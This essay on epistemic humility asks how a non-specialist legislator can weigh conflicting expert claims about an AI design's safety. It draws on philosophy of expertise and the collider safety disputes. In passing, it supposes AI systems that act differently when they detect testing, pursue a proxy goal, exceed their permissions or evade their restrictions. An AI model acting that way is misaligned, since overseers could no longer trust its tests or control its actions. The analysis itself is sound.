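# Epistemic humility and who is qualified to judge the safety of a proposed AI design

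## The problem of judging a design one cannot evaluate

Epistemic humility means recognising the limits of one's knowledge and setting one's confidence accordingly. It matters most where people must act on claims they cannot check, and many claims about artificial intelligence (AI) are now of this kind. Developers say that a new kind of system is safe, other specialists deny it, and the decision falls to people who cannot follow the technical argument. Philosophers since Plato have asked, more generally, how someone who lacks expert knowledge can tell who has it.

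A hypothetical legislator, who was a pharmacist before she entered parliament, must vote on a bill that would permit a company to build and run an AI system of a new design. The designers have testified that it is safe. Other specialists, whose degrees and publications look much the same to her, have testified that it could do grave harm on a large scale. She has read both submissions and understood most of the sentences, but she cannot tell whether any given technical claim is true.

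That makes her a non-specialist, meaning someone who cannot check the technical premises of the claim she is judging. An engineer who builds AI systems for a living may also be a non-specialist if the premises concern a part of the field he has never worked in.

### Why a bridge is easier

The witnesses mostly disagree about alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its designers or users intend. A system that shortens a hospital's waiting list by deleting patients from it is capable but not aligned. A proposed design is a plan for building and controlling a system. It covers what data the developers will train the system on, what behaviour they will reward, what the system may access or change, and which checks its outputs must pass before they lead to any action. Parts of the plan may not have been built yet, in which case even the specialists are arguing about something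 nobody has observed.

A safety claim states that a given AI design will not cause a specified kind of serious harm under specified conditions. "It is safe" and "it is dangerous" are both inadequate because they name neither the harm nor the conditions. The legislator can ask both sides to name them without knowing any computer science.

Engineers evaluating a bridge design know from samples how much load a grade of steel will bear, can calculate what each member must carry, and can inspect the members one at a time. Developers of a modern AI system instead choose a general structure, a body of data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure then adjusts a very large number of numerical settings until the system scores well. Nobody writes the rules by which the system ends up working. Researchers can study the settings afterwards, but there is no list of separate parts to inspect,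 and much of the evidence about what the system will do comes from trying it.

Testing a system gives only limited evidence that its design is safe. Tests cover a sample of situations, and the system may behave differently outside that sample. It may also behave differently once developers make it more capable, because it will then have options it lacked before. If the system can detect signs that it is being tested, good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere.

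Bridges have also failed in ways their builders did not expect. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge twisted apart in the wind in 1940, and engineers changed their methods afterwards. But they could learn from the collapse because the profession was still there to study it. The worst failure that the legislator has heard described may have no precedent, and so no failure rate for her to look up. The designers cannot show her a long record of similar systems running safely, nor can their critics cite a past example of the catastrophe.

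### Humility and its neighbours

Epistemic humility concerns the limits of her own knowledge and leaves open that somebody else in the hearing room knows a great deal. If she concluded instead that nobody knows, and that her guess is as good as anyone's, that would be scepticism. Scepticism is a claim about everybody's knowledge, and she is no better able to establish it than to establish that the design is safe.

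Or she might settle on 50% as the fair answer, making that her credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. This is a definite opinion, even if it looks modest, and using it as a neutral default quickly leads to incoherence. Suppose she gives 50% to the claim that the system will cause no catastrophe in its first year, and also 50% to the claim that it will cause none in its first ten. Ten safe years include a safe first year, so she can give both claims the same probability only if she is certain that a system that gets through the first year will get through the next nine, and she has no grounds for that certainty.

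In *Intellectual Humility*, Whitcomb, Battaly and colleagues (2015) define the trait as being properly attentive to one's intellectual limitations and "owning" them. Someone who owns a limitation believes she has it, attributes its bad results to it, admits it to others, cares about it, and regrets it without hostility. One of their examples is a newly promoted associate dean who knows he is terrible at budgets, overspends drastically, and blames his staff or the recession. He is aware of his limitation but does not own it. They place humility between arrogance, which involves overlooking one's limitations, and servility, which involves attending to little else. A legislator who abstained from every technical bill would be servile in this sense.

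A rival account, which Whitcomb and colleagues credit to the philosopher Allan Hazlett, treats humility as a matter of belief alone: the humble person is disposed to form proper attitudes about how well founded her own beliefs are. This suits the legislator's problem fairly well, because being humble in this sense is close to having the right credences. Whitcomb and colleagues object with the example of a man who correctly believes that his views on current affairs are wholly unjustified, yet keeps making proclamations and bristles when questioned. He satisfies the definition but is plainly not humble. The objection seems right about character. It would matter less if the legislator only had to write down a probability in private, but her speech and her vote influence other people, so what she does with her ignorance matters as well as what she believes about it.

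Epistemic humility, in the sense of recognising one's limits and setting one's confidence accordingly, draws on each account. Whitcomb and colleagues treat confidence that matches one's limits as a plausible effect of humility, not as part of it. They explain why such effects seem likely, but note that nobody had yet verified them by experiment.

Deference is adopting another person's opinion because of who holds it, without having checked the reasons. Humility often leads to deference. Whitcomb and colleagues expect a humble person to defer more readily to people who lack her limitations, and Greco's *Intellectual Humility and Social Epistemology* (2017) treats appreciating one's dependence on others as part of humility. Yet a person can defer without humility, by picking a favourite expert and repeating his conclusions with total confidence. And the legislator cannot defer to both groups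 of witnesses, because they contradict each other.

Epistemic humility is different from a modest manner. Haggard, Rowatt and colleagues (2018), in *Finding middle ground between intellectual arrogance and intellectual servility*, built a scale from the limitations-owning account of intellectual humility and found that scores on it correlated positively with assertiveness. Baehr (2022), in *Limitations-Owning and the Interpersonal Dimensions of Intellectual Humility*, argues that some of the courtesy people expect from the humble belongs to other virtues, although he also thinks that owning one's limitations has a social side. How bluntly or tentatively a witness speaks may not show how well he knows the limits of his own knowledge.

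### From Plato to Goldman

The legislator knows her limits, but that does not help her decide which witnesses to believe. In Plato's *Charmides*, Critias defines temperance as a kind of knowledge of knowledge, that is, knowing what one knows and what one does not. Socrates replies that a person with only this knowledge could tell that someone knows something, but not what he knows. To find out whether a man is a real physician, one must examine him on health and disease, which requires knowing medicine. Socrates concludes that only a physician can tell a physician from a pretender, and that in general a craftsman can recognise only others in his own craft. The legislator, a former pharmacist, could expose someone posing as a pharmacist but not someone posing as an AI expert.

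Tsouna (2022), in *The Argument from Benefit*, calls the argument a devastating attack on Critias' definition and suggests that it may include a joke at his expense. Early in the dialogue, Critias introduces Socrates as a doctor, thinking this is a ruse. If Socrates' argument is right, Critias could not have known whether Socrates was a doctor.

The modern version of the problem comes from the philosopher John Hardwig. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) observes that he believes endlessly many things for which he has no evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He argues that B can rationally believe a proposition if B has good reasons to believe that A, who made the inquiry, has good reasons to believe it. This holds even if B has not made the inquiry, could not make it, and cannot assess or even understand A's evidence. Hardwig concludes that it is sometimes irrational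 to think for oneself, a conclusion he expects many philosophers to dislike. A layperson may raise objections, but only people with the training can say whether those objections are any good.

Specialists also take claims on trust. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors, whose team examined some 300,000 events to isolate 47 of the kind they wanted. One author told Hardwig that many of the 99 would not know how a given number in the paper had been produced. The legislator's witnesses presumably rely on one another in much the same way, so her position differs from theirs partly in degree.

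In a later paper, published in 1991, Hardwig called this reliance "blind". *Evidence of expert's evidence is evidence*, by Moretti, explains that the layperson is blind to the expert's evidence, which she typically does not know and often could not. She may still have evidence of her own. Hardwig held that an expert's word gives her a reason to believe a proposition without being evidence that it is true, but Moretti argues that this is a mistake. Suppose an expert asserts a proposition P. If the assertion makes the layperson more confident that the expert has strong evidence for P, and learning that the expert has such evidence would make her more confident in P, then the assertion also makes her more confident in P, provided that it does not count against P once she knows whether the expert has strong evidence.

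Suppose the legislator would be 0.9 confident that the design is safe if the designers have strong evidence, and 0.4 confident if they do not. Before the hearing, she puts the probability that they have strong evidence at 0.3, so her credence that the design is safe is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. The designers testify with assurance, and she raises the probability that they have strong evidence to 0.6, which raises her credence in safety to 0.70. Then the critics testify. If she cannot tell whom to believe and lowers that probability back to 0.3, her credence in safety returns to 0.55, and she has learned nothing from the hearing.

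Moretti confines the argument to the natural sciences and mathematics, because in social matters an expert's prediction can help cause or prevent what it predicts. A safety claim may not fall entirely within those fields, because an expert's reassurance could lead a system's operators to drop their precautions.

Hardwig offers little help when experts disagree. He grants that a layperson may reasonably refuse to defer to someone who has an interest in the outcome or is covering for colleagues, and that she may be able to rank experts by asking other experts. If the best experts still disagree, she must suspend belief or, if she cannot, form one on what he calls an "admittedly nonrational basis". The legislator is in this position. She can suspend belief, but she still has to vote or abstain, and either choice has effects.

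Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether novices, while remaining novices, can make justified judgments about which of two rival experts is more credible. Scientists judge one another partly by using their own opinions about the subject, but a novice has no such opinions or does not trust them. The novice also can't choose between the experts by relying on the principle, held by some philosophers, that people may by default believe what others tell them, because it applies equally to both experts and they cannot both be right.

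Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses contradict each other. The juror did not see the crime, but he can still find out whether each witness was at the scene and how good each one's eyesight is. Similarly, a novice who lacks an expert's reasons may have other reasons for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. Goldman thinks Hardwig gave this possibility too little attention. Goldman lists several kinds of evidence that might supply such reasons, from the experts' conduct in debate to their past record. He claims only that a novice can succeed, not that it is easy or always possible.

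If he is right, outsiders can get around Plato's argument, which assumes that the only test of a physician is a medical one. But they can do so only where they can check something that goes with competence, as good eyesight goes with reliable witnessing. It is harder to say how much evidence of this kind exists for AI safety than for medicine, where patients recover or die in large numbers and other people can count them.

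### Three questions inside "who is qualified?"

When members of the legislator's committee ask who is qualified to judge the design, they may be asking who can estimate the risk. That requires expertise in the objective sense, which Goldman explains roughly as having many true beliefs in a domain and the skill to apply them to new questions. Nobody may be able to estimate this particular risk well, even if some people are much better at it than others.

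Asking who is qualified to judge a design's safety may mean asking who can recognise the people able to estimate it. Reputation is an imperfect guide because, as Grundmann points out in *Experts*, some geniuses are unrecognised and some charlatans have excellent reputations. Plato thought that only fellow practitioners could recognise experts, but Goldman allows that an outsider might sometimes be able to do it well enough. A law that appoints auditors presupposes some answer, since somebody has to choose them.

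Or they may be asking who may decide what risk is acceptable, which technical skill does not settle. Near the end of the dialogue, Plato has Socrates imagine a state in which every false pilot, doctor or general is detected. Medicine would still make people healthy there, and the pilot's skill would still save lives at sea. But Socrates says that whether people would be better off depends on a different knowledge, that of good and evil. Nothing in the dialogue implies that winning an election confers this knowledge. The legislator has the right to decide because the people who would bear the risk have a claim to a say in it, and she answers to them.

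The word "safe" often combines an estimate of risk with a decision to accept it. A designer who calls a system safe may mean that he puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a thousand and finds that tolerable, but he has no special authority on whether that risk is tolerable. A legislator would be mistaken to assume that her right to vote on the risk makes her able to measure it. Two members of her committee could accept the designer's estimate, agree about the design's possible benefits for medicine, and still vote on opposite sides without either making a technical error.

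## How confident to be in a safety argument one cannot check

When pressed to name the harm and the conditions, the designers tell the legislator that their system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in its first ten years. They support this figure with a long technical argument that she cannot follow and the critics say is wrong. It seems she must either believe the figure or ignore it.

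There is a better option, which Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) set out in *Probing the Improbable*. When an expert calculates the probability of a disaster, they point out, he is really giving the probability of the disaster if his argument is sound. The argument may contain a flaw he has missed, and no argument can fully allow for its own failure. Write A for "the argument is sound", and read the vertical bar as "given that". Then:

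P(failure) = P(failure | A) × P(A) + P(failure | not A) × P(not A)

The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people who disagree about the result must disagree about the numbers that go into it. The designers supply P(failure | A), which is 1 in 10,000, and the legislator has to supply the other numbers.

Suppose she gives the argument a 90% chance of being sound, and thinks the risk would be 5% if it is not. Her estimate is then 0.0001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.00509, or about 0.5%, which is about fifty times what the designers claim. Almost all of it comes from the second term. If the designers lowered their estimate to one in a billion, hers would still be 0.5%.

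The 5% needs some care. An unsound argument can have a true conclusion, so the figure expresses how dangerous she would think the design if she learned that the argument for it was worthless. Nothing in the designers' submission tells her this. It is her own assumption, and the result rises and falls with it almost in proportion:

| Chance that the argument is sound | Result if the risk without it is 1% | Result if it is 5% | Result if it is 20% |
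|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02% | 0.06% | 0.2% |
| 90% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% |
| 50% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 10% |

The designers could fairly object that her estimate of the risk rests on a number she simply picked. *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on the blog Reflective Altruism, makes the general objection that if someone may assign even 1% to an implausible disaster without new evidence, a large enough disaster will always seem worth worrying about. She has no full answer to this, but she has to assume some level of risk for the case where the designers' argument is worthless. She would reach their own figure of 1 in 10,000 only if she thought the risk was that low even in that case, and then she would not have needed their argument.

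### Where arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide the ways an argument can fail into errors of theory, of model and of calculation. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin used the Earth's heat to calculate its age to be between 20 and 40 million years. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth, so his theory was inadequate. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, and the fallout killed a fisherman. An error of calculation lost NASA a Mars probe in 1999, when one piece of software produced figures in imperial units that another treated as metric.

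An argument is sound only if it has none of these faults, so the legislator can estimate how likely it is to be sound by considering the theory, the model and the calculation in turn. For an AI design, the theory might be a view of how training shapes what a system pursues. The model might be the assumption that the tests resemble the conditions of use, and the calculation would include the software that scored the tests. If she were 95% confident in the theory, 96% confident in the model given the theory, and 99% confident in the calculation given both, she would be about 90% confident that the argument is sound.

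She can also look at how often specialists make mistakes. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all of them got as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. They treat this as a lower limit on serious flaws, since many flawed papers never meet the standard for retraction. Another study they cite found errors, mostly in rounding and copying, in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*. None of these rates comes from AI research, but they suggest that she can assign a 10% chance to a serious flaw without insulting the designers, particularly when part of the design does not exist yet and other specialists dispute the argument.

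This correction matters most when the stated risk is very small. If the designers had stated a 10% risk, a small chance of error in their argument would hardly have changed her estimate.

### The dispute over the colliders

Ord and colleagues had in mind the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a particle accelerator in a 27-kilometre tunnel near Geneva. It was about to start, and critics feared that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The dispute had begun nine years earlier over a smaller American machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island.

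The legal scholar Eric Johnson tells the early history in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A reader of *Scientific American* asked in 1999 whether RHIC might make black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but he also mentioned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of an unfamiliar kind of matter. In theory, a negatively charged strangelet could attract ordinary atomic nuclei, convert them and keep growing until it had consumed the planet. Wilczek thought this implausible too, but the press reported it, and the laboratory asked him and three colleagues for a report.

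*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by four physicists, declared such mechanisms "firmly excluded" by established physical laws. As observational evidence, it also cited the Moon, which has survived billions of years of being struck by cosmic rays (fast particles from space) with comparable energies.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) explained a gap in the usual form of that argument in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the debris flies on at nearly the speed of light, and any strangelet in it would probably break up in its next collision. Two beams colliding head-on could leave a strangelet almost at rest, and a slow one might survive. To close the gap, they considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would have ended up in newly forming stars and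 destroyed them, and astronomers do not see enough exploding stars for this to happen often. They concluded that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years.

*A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), by the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent, shows that this conclusion does not follow. The calculation gives only an upper limit on the risk, 2 in a billion for each year of running. Over 500 million years those limits add up to 1, so the result is compatible with a high probability that RHIC would destroy the Earth in that time. The Brookhaven committee had made a similar mistake. Its first draft described a limit of about 1 in 10,000, reached on cautious assumptions, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The committee withdrew such remarks after Kent criticised them, but still held that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves. Kent understood that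 the US government had authorised the experiments partly because of the first draft.

RHIC had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out another flaw in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* The Earth's survival is weak evidence that such catastrophes are rare, because nobody is left to observe the planets that were destroyed. They argued instead from the date of the Earth's formation, and put the risk from accelerators at no more than one in a trillion per year. This argument also needed correcting. Kent objected in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that, for most of the catastrophes they discussed, the Earth's date of formation is no evidence of how often planets are destroyed. In a revised version, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent among others and rely, for most scenarios, on the survival of other planets and old stars.

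The argument about black holes changed too, as *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) recounts. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, on certain assumptions, the LHC could. A group convened by CERN, which runs the LHC, replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process nobody had observed. The next year a pioneer of the theory of evaporating black holes questioned whether the process was real.

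CERN then commissioned the review that Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) published as *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*. Johnson writes that CERN had by then stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but the review keeps it and adds arguments that do not depend on it. If the black holes did not evaporate, most of them would carry an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped charged black holes made by cosmic rays and accumulated billions of them without any visible effect. For black holes that were both stable and neutral, the review uses calculations from Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. On some assumptions these black holes would grow too slowly to do any harm within the Earth's natural lifetime, and on the rest they would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

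Ord and colleagues regard these layers as a real improvement. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being flawed and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is only 1%. The benefit shrinks if the arguments share an assumption.

Four of the review's five authors worked at CERN. Five members of the CERN Scientific Policy Committee, which CERN described as 20 independent external scientists, endorsed the review in the *SPC Report on LSAG Documents*. John Ellis, the review's first author, later told a magazine that such reviews were a "foregone conclusion", though he added that the community was entitled to expect CERN to show that its safety arguments were valid. Johnson thinks the series of failed and replaced arguments could be a sign of research aimed at a result. It could also mean that the physicists had good general reasons for confidence but wrote them down carelessly.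 In terms of the formula, their record suggests a fairly high chance that any single argument was flawed, but it does not show how dangerous the machine would have been without the arguments.

Even the 2008 review did not satisfy Ord and colleagues. They reasoned that if society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, and the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, then the chance of destroying the Earth if it was flawed would have to be below 0.15%. They saw no good argument for a figure that low, and asked for more analysis by a group with expertise beyond physics. CERN started the machine that year, and physicists later used it to discover the Higgs boson.

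### Calibration and resilience

The Earth's survival does not show that the physicists' numbers were right, because it would almost certainly have survived whether the chance of disaster was one in a million or one in a billion. People normally judge probability estimates by their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if, of all the days on which she gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains on about 70%. A few hundred forecasts will show whether her percentages can be trusted, though a single dry day will not.

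Nobody can check the designers' figure by counting catastrophes. Even if 30,000 comparable systems had run without one, and there are not that many, the true rate could still be 1 in 10,000, because at that rate a run this long without a catastrophe would happen about 5% of the time. Ord and colleagues suggest testing the argument's predictions about smaller failures, if it makes any. If the designers' reasoning implies that the system will exceed its permissions about once in 1,000 tasks, somebody can run 100,000 tasks and count how often it does. A count that matched the prediction would support the reasoning, although a catastrophe might still happen in some other way.

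A credence can also be more or less resilient, meaning hard to change with new evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen heads about half the time will give heads a 50% chance on the next toss, and five heads in a row will barely change her credence. She may also give heads 50% on a bent coin she has never tossed, but there the same five heads should change her credence a lot.

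Like the estimate for the bent coin, the legislator's 0.5% has low resilience. If a respected specialist found a serious gap in the argument and she lowered its chance of being sound to 50%, her estimate would rise to 2.5%. If an independent team checked everything and she raised that chance to 99%, her estimate would fall to 0.06%. The two results differ by a factor of about forty. This low resilience gives her a reason to pay for more evidence if she can get it before the company does something irreversible, but no reason to change her estimate today, since the evidence might go either way.

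### Why "I cannot tell" is not 50%

When she knows nothing about the particular case, she can start from the base rate, which is how often something occurs in a relevant group. As a pharmacist, she would have done this if a stranger had asked whether he had a disease that affects one person in 10,000. She could not have told by looking at him, but her credence would have been close to 1 in 10,000. She can do the same here, even though her estimate is fragile, instead of going back to the 50% default that gave incoherent answers about one safe year and ten.

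Without a base rate, a probability of one half depends on how she divides up the question. If the possibilities are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", equal shares give each 50%. But she could split "catastrophe" into misuse, an accident and the system pursuing the wrong goal, and equal shares would then make the chance of a catastrophe 75%. If she instead kept "catastrophe" as one possibility and split "no catastrophe" into four, the chance would be 20%, even though she knows equally little in all three cases.

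Base rates for a new AI design are hard to find. She might count past warnings that a technology would end the world. None has come true, but nobody would be left to record one that had. She might also count new software that misbehaved in ways its makers had not foreseen. There are many such cases, nearly all of them harmless compared with the end of the world. Neither group fits well, but they can make her hesitate to put the risk if the designers' argument fails as high as 20% or as low as 1 in 10,000. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the launch of the space shuttle *Challenger* and argues that decisions about risk often have to use imprecise and contested probabilities taken from experts' qualitative judgements. The shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either, and doing nothing was one of the options they had to compare.

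### When every argument sounds convincing

So far the legislator has estimated the chance that the designers' argument is sound. She might also read it carefully, find it persuasive, and raise her estimate. The blogger Scott Alexander (2013) explains in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* why this can be a mistake.

As a young man, Alexander read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history around catastrophes in the solar system, and found him obviously right. Then he read the rebuttals and found those obviously right, and so on through several more rounds. He stopped switching sides after reading other cranks. Each presented evidence he found overwhelming for a theory that excluded the others, so he concluded that he would believe anything about ancient history. Since then he has accepted what archaeology professors think and has not let arguments in the field change his mind, however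 good they sound.

How far an argument should move someone depends on how well she can tell good arguments from bad ones in that field. Suppose she gives a claim a 10% probability before hearing an argument for it, and would find the argument convincing 80% of the time if the claim were true. If she would also find it convincing 80% of the time if the claim were false, being convinced is no evidence for the claim, and she should stay at 10%. If she would find it convincing only 40% of the time when the claim was false, she should go up to about 18%.

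Alexander overstates his case when he says he would refuse to admit even the slightest possibility that the argument is right, since staying at 10% still admits a 10% possibility. He also limits the policy to fields that he knows little about and that are notorious for deceptive arguments. In most other fields, he trusts his own reasoning.

If everybody followed this policy, nobody outside a field would listen to a correct but strange-sounding alarm. Alexander concedes much of this. He writes that people who lack his learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something basic is wrong and make others consider it. So society needs some people who take strange arguments seriously, and others who wait until tests and institutions have sorted them. His example of waiting is medicine, where responsible doctors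 ignore exciting new studies until reviewers have combined and checked them.

Another reply is that the policy only requires her to disregard how convincing an argument sounds. She can still consider a warning backed by a successful prediction or by a test that outsiders can repeat, since that is a different kind of evidence. And if she cannot judge arguments about AI, she should discount eloquent reassurances as much as eloquent warnings.

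These replies help less with AI than with ancient history. Alexander could defer to a consensus of professors, but the legislator's specialists are divided, and she has no settled opinion to return to. Waiting also does little harm when the question is the date of a pharaoh. If a first AI failure could be catastrophic, institutions may finish checking a warning too late. Although that danger does not make her a better judge of the arguments, it is a reason to get them checked quickly and perhaps to delay the system in the meantime.

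### Confident predictions of catastrophe

The same formula applies to the critics' arguments. Suppose a critic testifies that the design is 99% certain to cause a catastrophe. If the legislator gives his argument a 30% chance of being sound, and again puts the risk at 5% if it is not, her estimate is 0.99 × 0.3 + 0.05 × 0.7 = 0.332, or about 33%. Even if she thought the argument 90% likely to be sound, the chance of escaping catastrophe would be about 10%, ten times the 1% implied by the critic's estimate. Ord and colleagues note that doubt about an argument raises a very low estimate and lowers a very high one.

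Alarming arguments contain errors too. Shortly before the LHC started, the astrophysicist Rainer Plaga described a type of black hole that might emit radiation at a dangerous rate, some 10 million billion watts. In *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes*, Giddings and Mangano (2008) replied that he had used a formula outside the range where it holds. They calculated an output of about a tenth of a millionth of a watt, which would make his figure too high by a factor of 10²³. Giddings and Mangano were defending their own earlier work, and Johnson notes that they answered only some of Plaga's points before the start-up. Even so, their reply gave outsiders who were alarmed by Plaga's figure good reason to reconsider.

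Whichever side the legislator listens to, she ends up with a rough probability, which does not by itself tell her how to vote. Dar and colleagues had presented their limit on the risk as reassuring, but Kent multiplied it by the world's population and found that it allowed up to 120 expected deaths. He calculated that, to be consistent with existing policy on radiation hazards, the risk of global catastrophe would have to be no higher than about one in a million billion per year. The physicist Arthur Compton reportedly said that he would have called off the first atomic bomb tests, during the Second World War, only if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million. Compton was weighing the risk against losing a war, while Kent was weighing it against the benefits of a physics experiment.

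For the AI design, 0.5% might be far too much if the system would only make advertising cheaper, but acceptable if it would replace a system she thought more dangerous. Refusing the permit also carries risks, such as the company building the system in a country with no inspectors, and any argument that a ban would be safe may also be unsound.

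## What expertise about AI safety consists of

The legislator's estimate of the risk depends on how likely she thinks the designers' argument is to be sound. Her estimate would be more reliable if someone competent assessed the argument for her, but first she needs some idea of what that person would have to know.

### Knowing the answers and knowing the debate

Goldman requires an expert to have both true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. An expert must have more true beliefs about the field, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. In a field where almost everybody is wrong, someone could meet that standard while knowing little, so the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs. Somebody who had memorised a pharmacology textbook might have the beliefs, but would lack the skill if he could not work out how to treat a patient whose combination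 of drugs was not in the book.

Goldman distinguishes a field's primary questions, which its researchers mainly want to answer, from its secondary questions, which are about the existing evidence and arguments and what prominent researchers make of them. Whether a given AI design will cause a catastrophe is a primary question. An expert in Goldman's strong sense knows a great deal about the answers to both kinds of question, while an expert in his weak sense needs to know only about the secondary ones. If two well-read specialists hold opposite views on the primary questions, the one who is largely wrong is an expert only in the weak sense.

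The legislator therefore cannot tell which of her witnesses are experts in the strong sense unless she already knows who is right. Perhaps none of them are. A designer might correctly believe that a far more capable successor to his system would be safe, but he could be right by luck, without the body of knowledge that expertise requires. People can still be experts in the strong sense on narrower questions that they have answered, such as how often the present system exceeds its permissions or whether a certain safeguard stops a known attack. The same witness could be a strong expert on those questions and only a weak one on the successor.

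Grundmann prefers to define an expert as someone who has more evidence than most people at the time, reasons better from it, and is competent enough as a result. He thinks expertise should not be measured by the number of true beliefs a person has. He imagines Max, who cannot do advanced mathematics but has a friend, a world-famous mathematician, who immediately answers all his questions. Max can acquire as many true mathematical beliefs as he likes this way without becoming a mathematician. *Epistemic Trespassing* (Ballantyne 2019) also defines expertise by evidence and skill, and counts Newton as an expert on the physics of his day although many of his views were mistaken.

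On these definitions, people could be experts on AI safety before anyone knows the answers, but only if their methods are good enough. Grundmann accepts Ptolemy as an expert astronomer for his time, even though Ptolemy did not know that the Earth goes round the Sun. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted roughly where the planets would appear. Grundmann does not accept Franz Gall, who judged people's personalities from the shape of their skulls, because nobody can do that competently. Someone who has read everything about how future AI systems will behave may be in Ptolemy's position or in Gall's, and it is hard to say which until people have checked some predictions.

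### Talking like a practitioner

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish people who can do the work of a field from people who can only talk about it well. A plumber who can install central heating has contributory expertise. A researcher who has spent years among plumbers and can discuss a difficult installation as they would has interactional expertise, even if he could not fit a pipe. Collins and Evans think nobody can get interactional expertise from books alone, because practitioners' talk relies on much knowledge they never write down.

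Collins tested the idea on himself. He had been following gravitational-wave physicists since 1972, and in the mid-2000s he tried to pass as one. A physicist put seven technical questions to Collins and to a real gravitational-wave physicist. Nine others read both sets of answers with the names removed, knowing that one set was Collins's, and seven could not tell which. *An Imitation Game concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2016) describes a more elaborate test with eight questions, which also included other kinds of physicists and other sociologists. Collins reports that his marks compared well with theirs.

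Peer reviewers and managers of technical projects often have to judge work they could not have done themselves. So an adviser who had spent years talking with AI researchers might be useful to a legislator without having trained a model. Journalism shows the difference such familiarity can make. Late in the British scare over the MMR vaccine, specialist health reporters no longer found the alarming claims credible, and those who still presented the dispute as evenly balanced were often general reporters.

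But Collins passed because his answers resembled those of a working physicist. If the physicists had all made the same mistake, he would probably have learned it too. AI safety specialists disagree about the main question, and an adviser who has spent years with one group may have learned to talk like that group.

### Five competences in one claim

Suppose the designers make their safety claim more specific. Their system will manage the ordering and distribution of medicines for a country's hospitals, and they claim it will not cause a shortage that kills more than 100 people in its first year, provided staff can override its decisions.

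Machine-learning researchers can assess whether the training is likely to produce the behaviour the designers describe. Alignment theorists can ask whether a system that behaves well in tests has learned the intended goal or a different one that produces the same behaviour only in the tests. Security specialists can assess whether an intruder could corrupt the system, or whether the system could get round its own restrictions. Safety engineers can work out what happens when several things fail together, such as the system making a mistake on a night when the staff have stopped checking its orders. Someone also has to know how medicine shortages kill people and how soon a hospital would notice a shortage.

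The legislator, as a former pharmacist, may know more than any of the witnesses about that last point, though she is still a non-specialist on the rest. If the designers assumed hospitals hold three weeks' supply of a drug, and she knows they hold three days', she has found a flaw in the argument without understanding any of the machine learning.

No one person needs all five competences, just as no one physicist needed to know how to produce every number in the 99-author physics paper Hardwig discusses. A team can cover them if someone competent checks each part and someone checks that the parts fit together. But excellence in one part does not make up for failure in another. Good training, for example, does little to make a system safe if an intruder can change its orders.

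### Experts outside their own field

Ballantyne defines an epistemic trespasser as someone who is competent to judge questions in one field but passes judgment in another where they lack that competence. For example, the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes, claimed that very large doses of vitamin C could treat cancer, but studies did not find the effects he had promised. Ballantyne objects to people holding confident opinions on questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions.

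Experts can easily trespass without noticing, because many questions are what Ballantyne calls "hybridized", meaning that answering them requires evidence or skills from more than one field. Explaining the extinction of the dinosaurs requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and assessing the claim about the hospital system requires at least the five competences above. A witness who confidently answers such a question alone is almost certainly trespassing in at least one field.

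Ballantyne considers three replies a trespasser might make. The trespasser could say that the other field has nothing relevant to offer, but showing this usually takes some knowledge of that field. He could say that his own evidence settles the question, but then he would have to explain why the debate is still going on. Or he could say that his skills carry over. Psychologists have found that skills carry over more readily between similar tasks than between very different ones. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than other boys when the experimenters changed the depth of an underwater target. In another, professional historians interpreted conflicting documents about a battle of the American Revolution better than school pupils, but the specialists in American history did best.

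Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, think that outsiders have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they think outsiders also need a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking the specialists' opinions and the shape of their debate very seriously.

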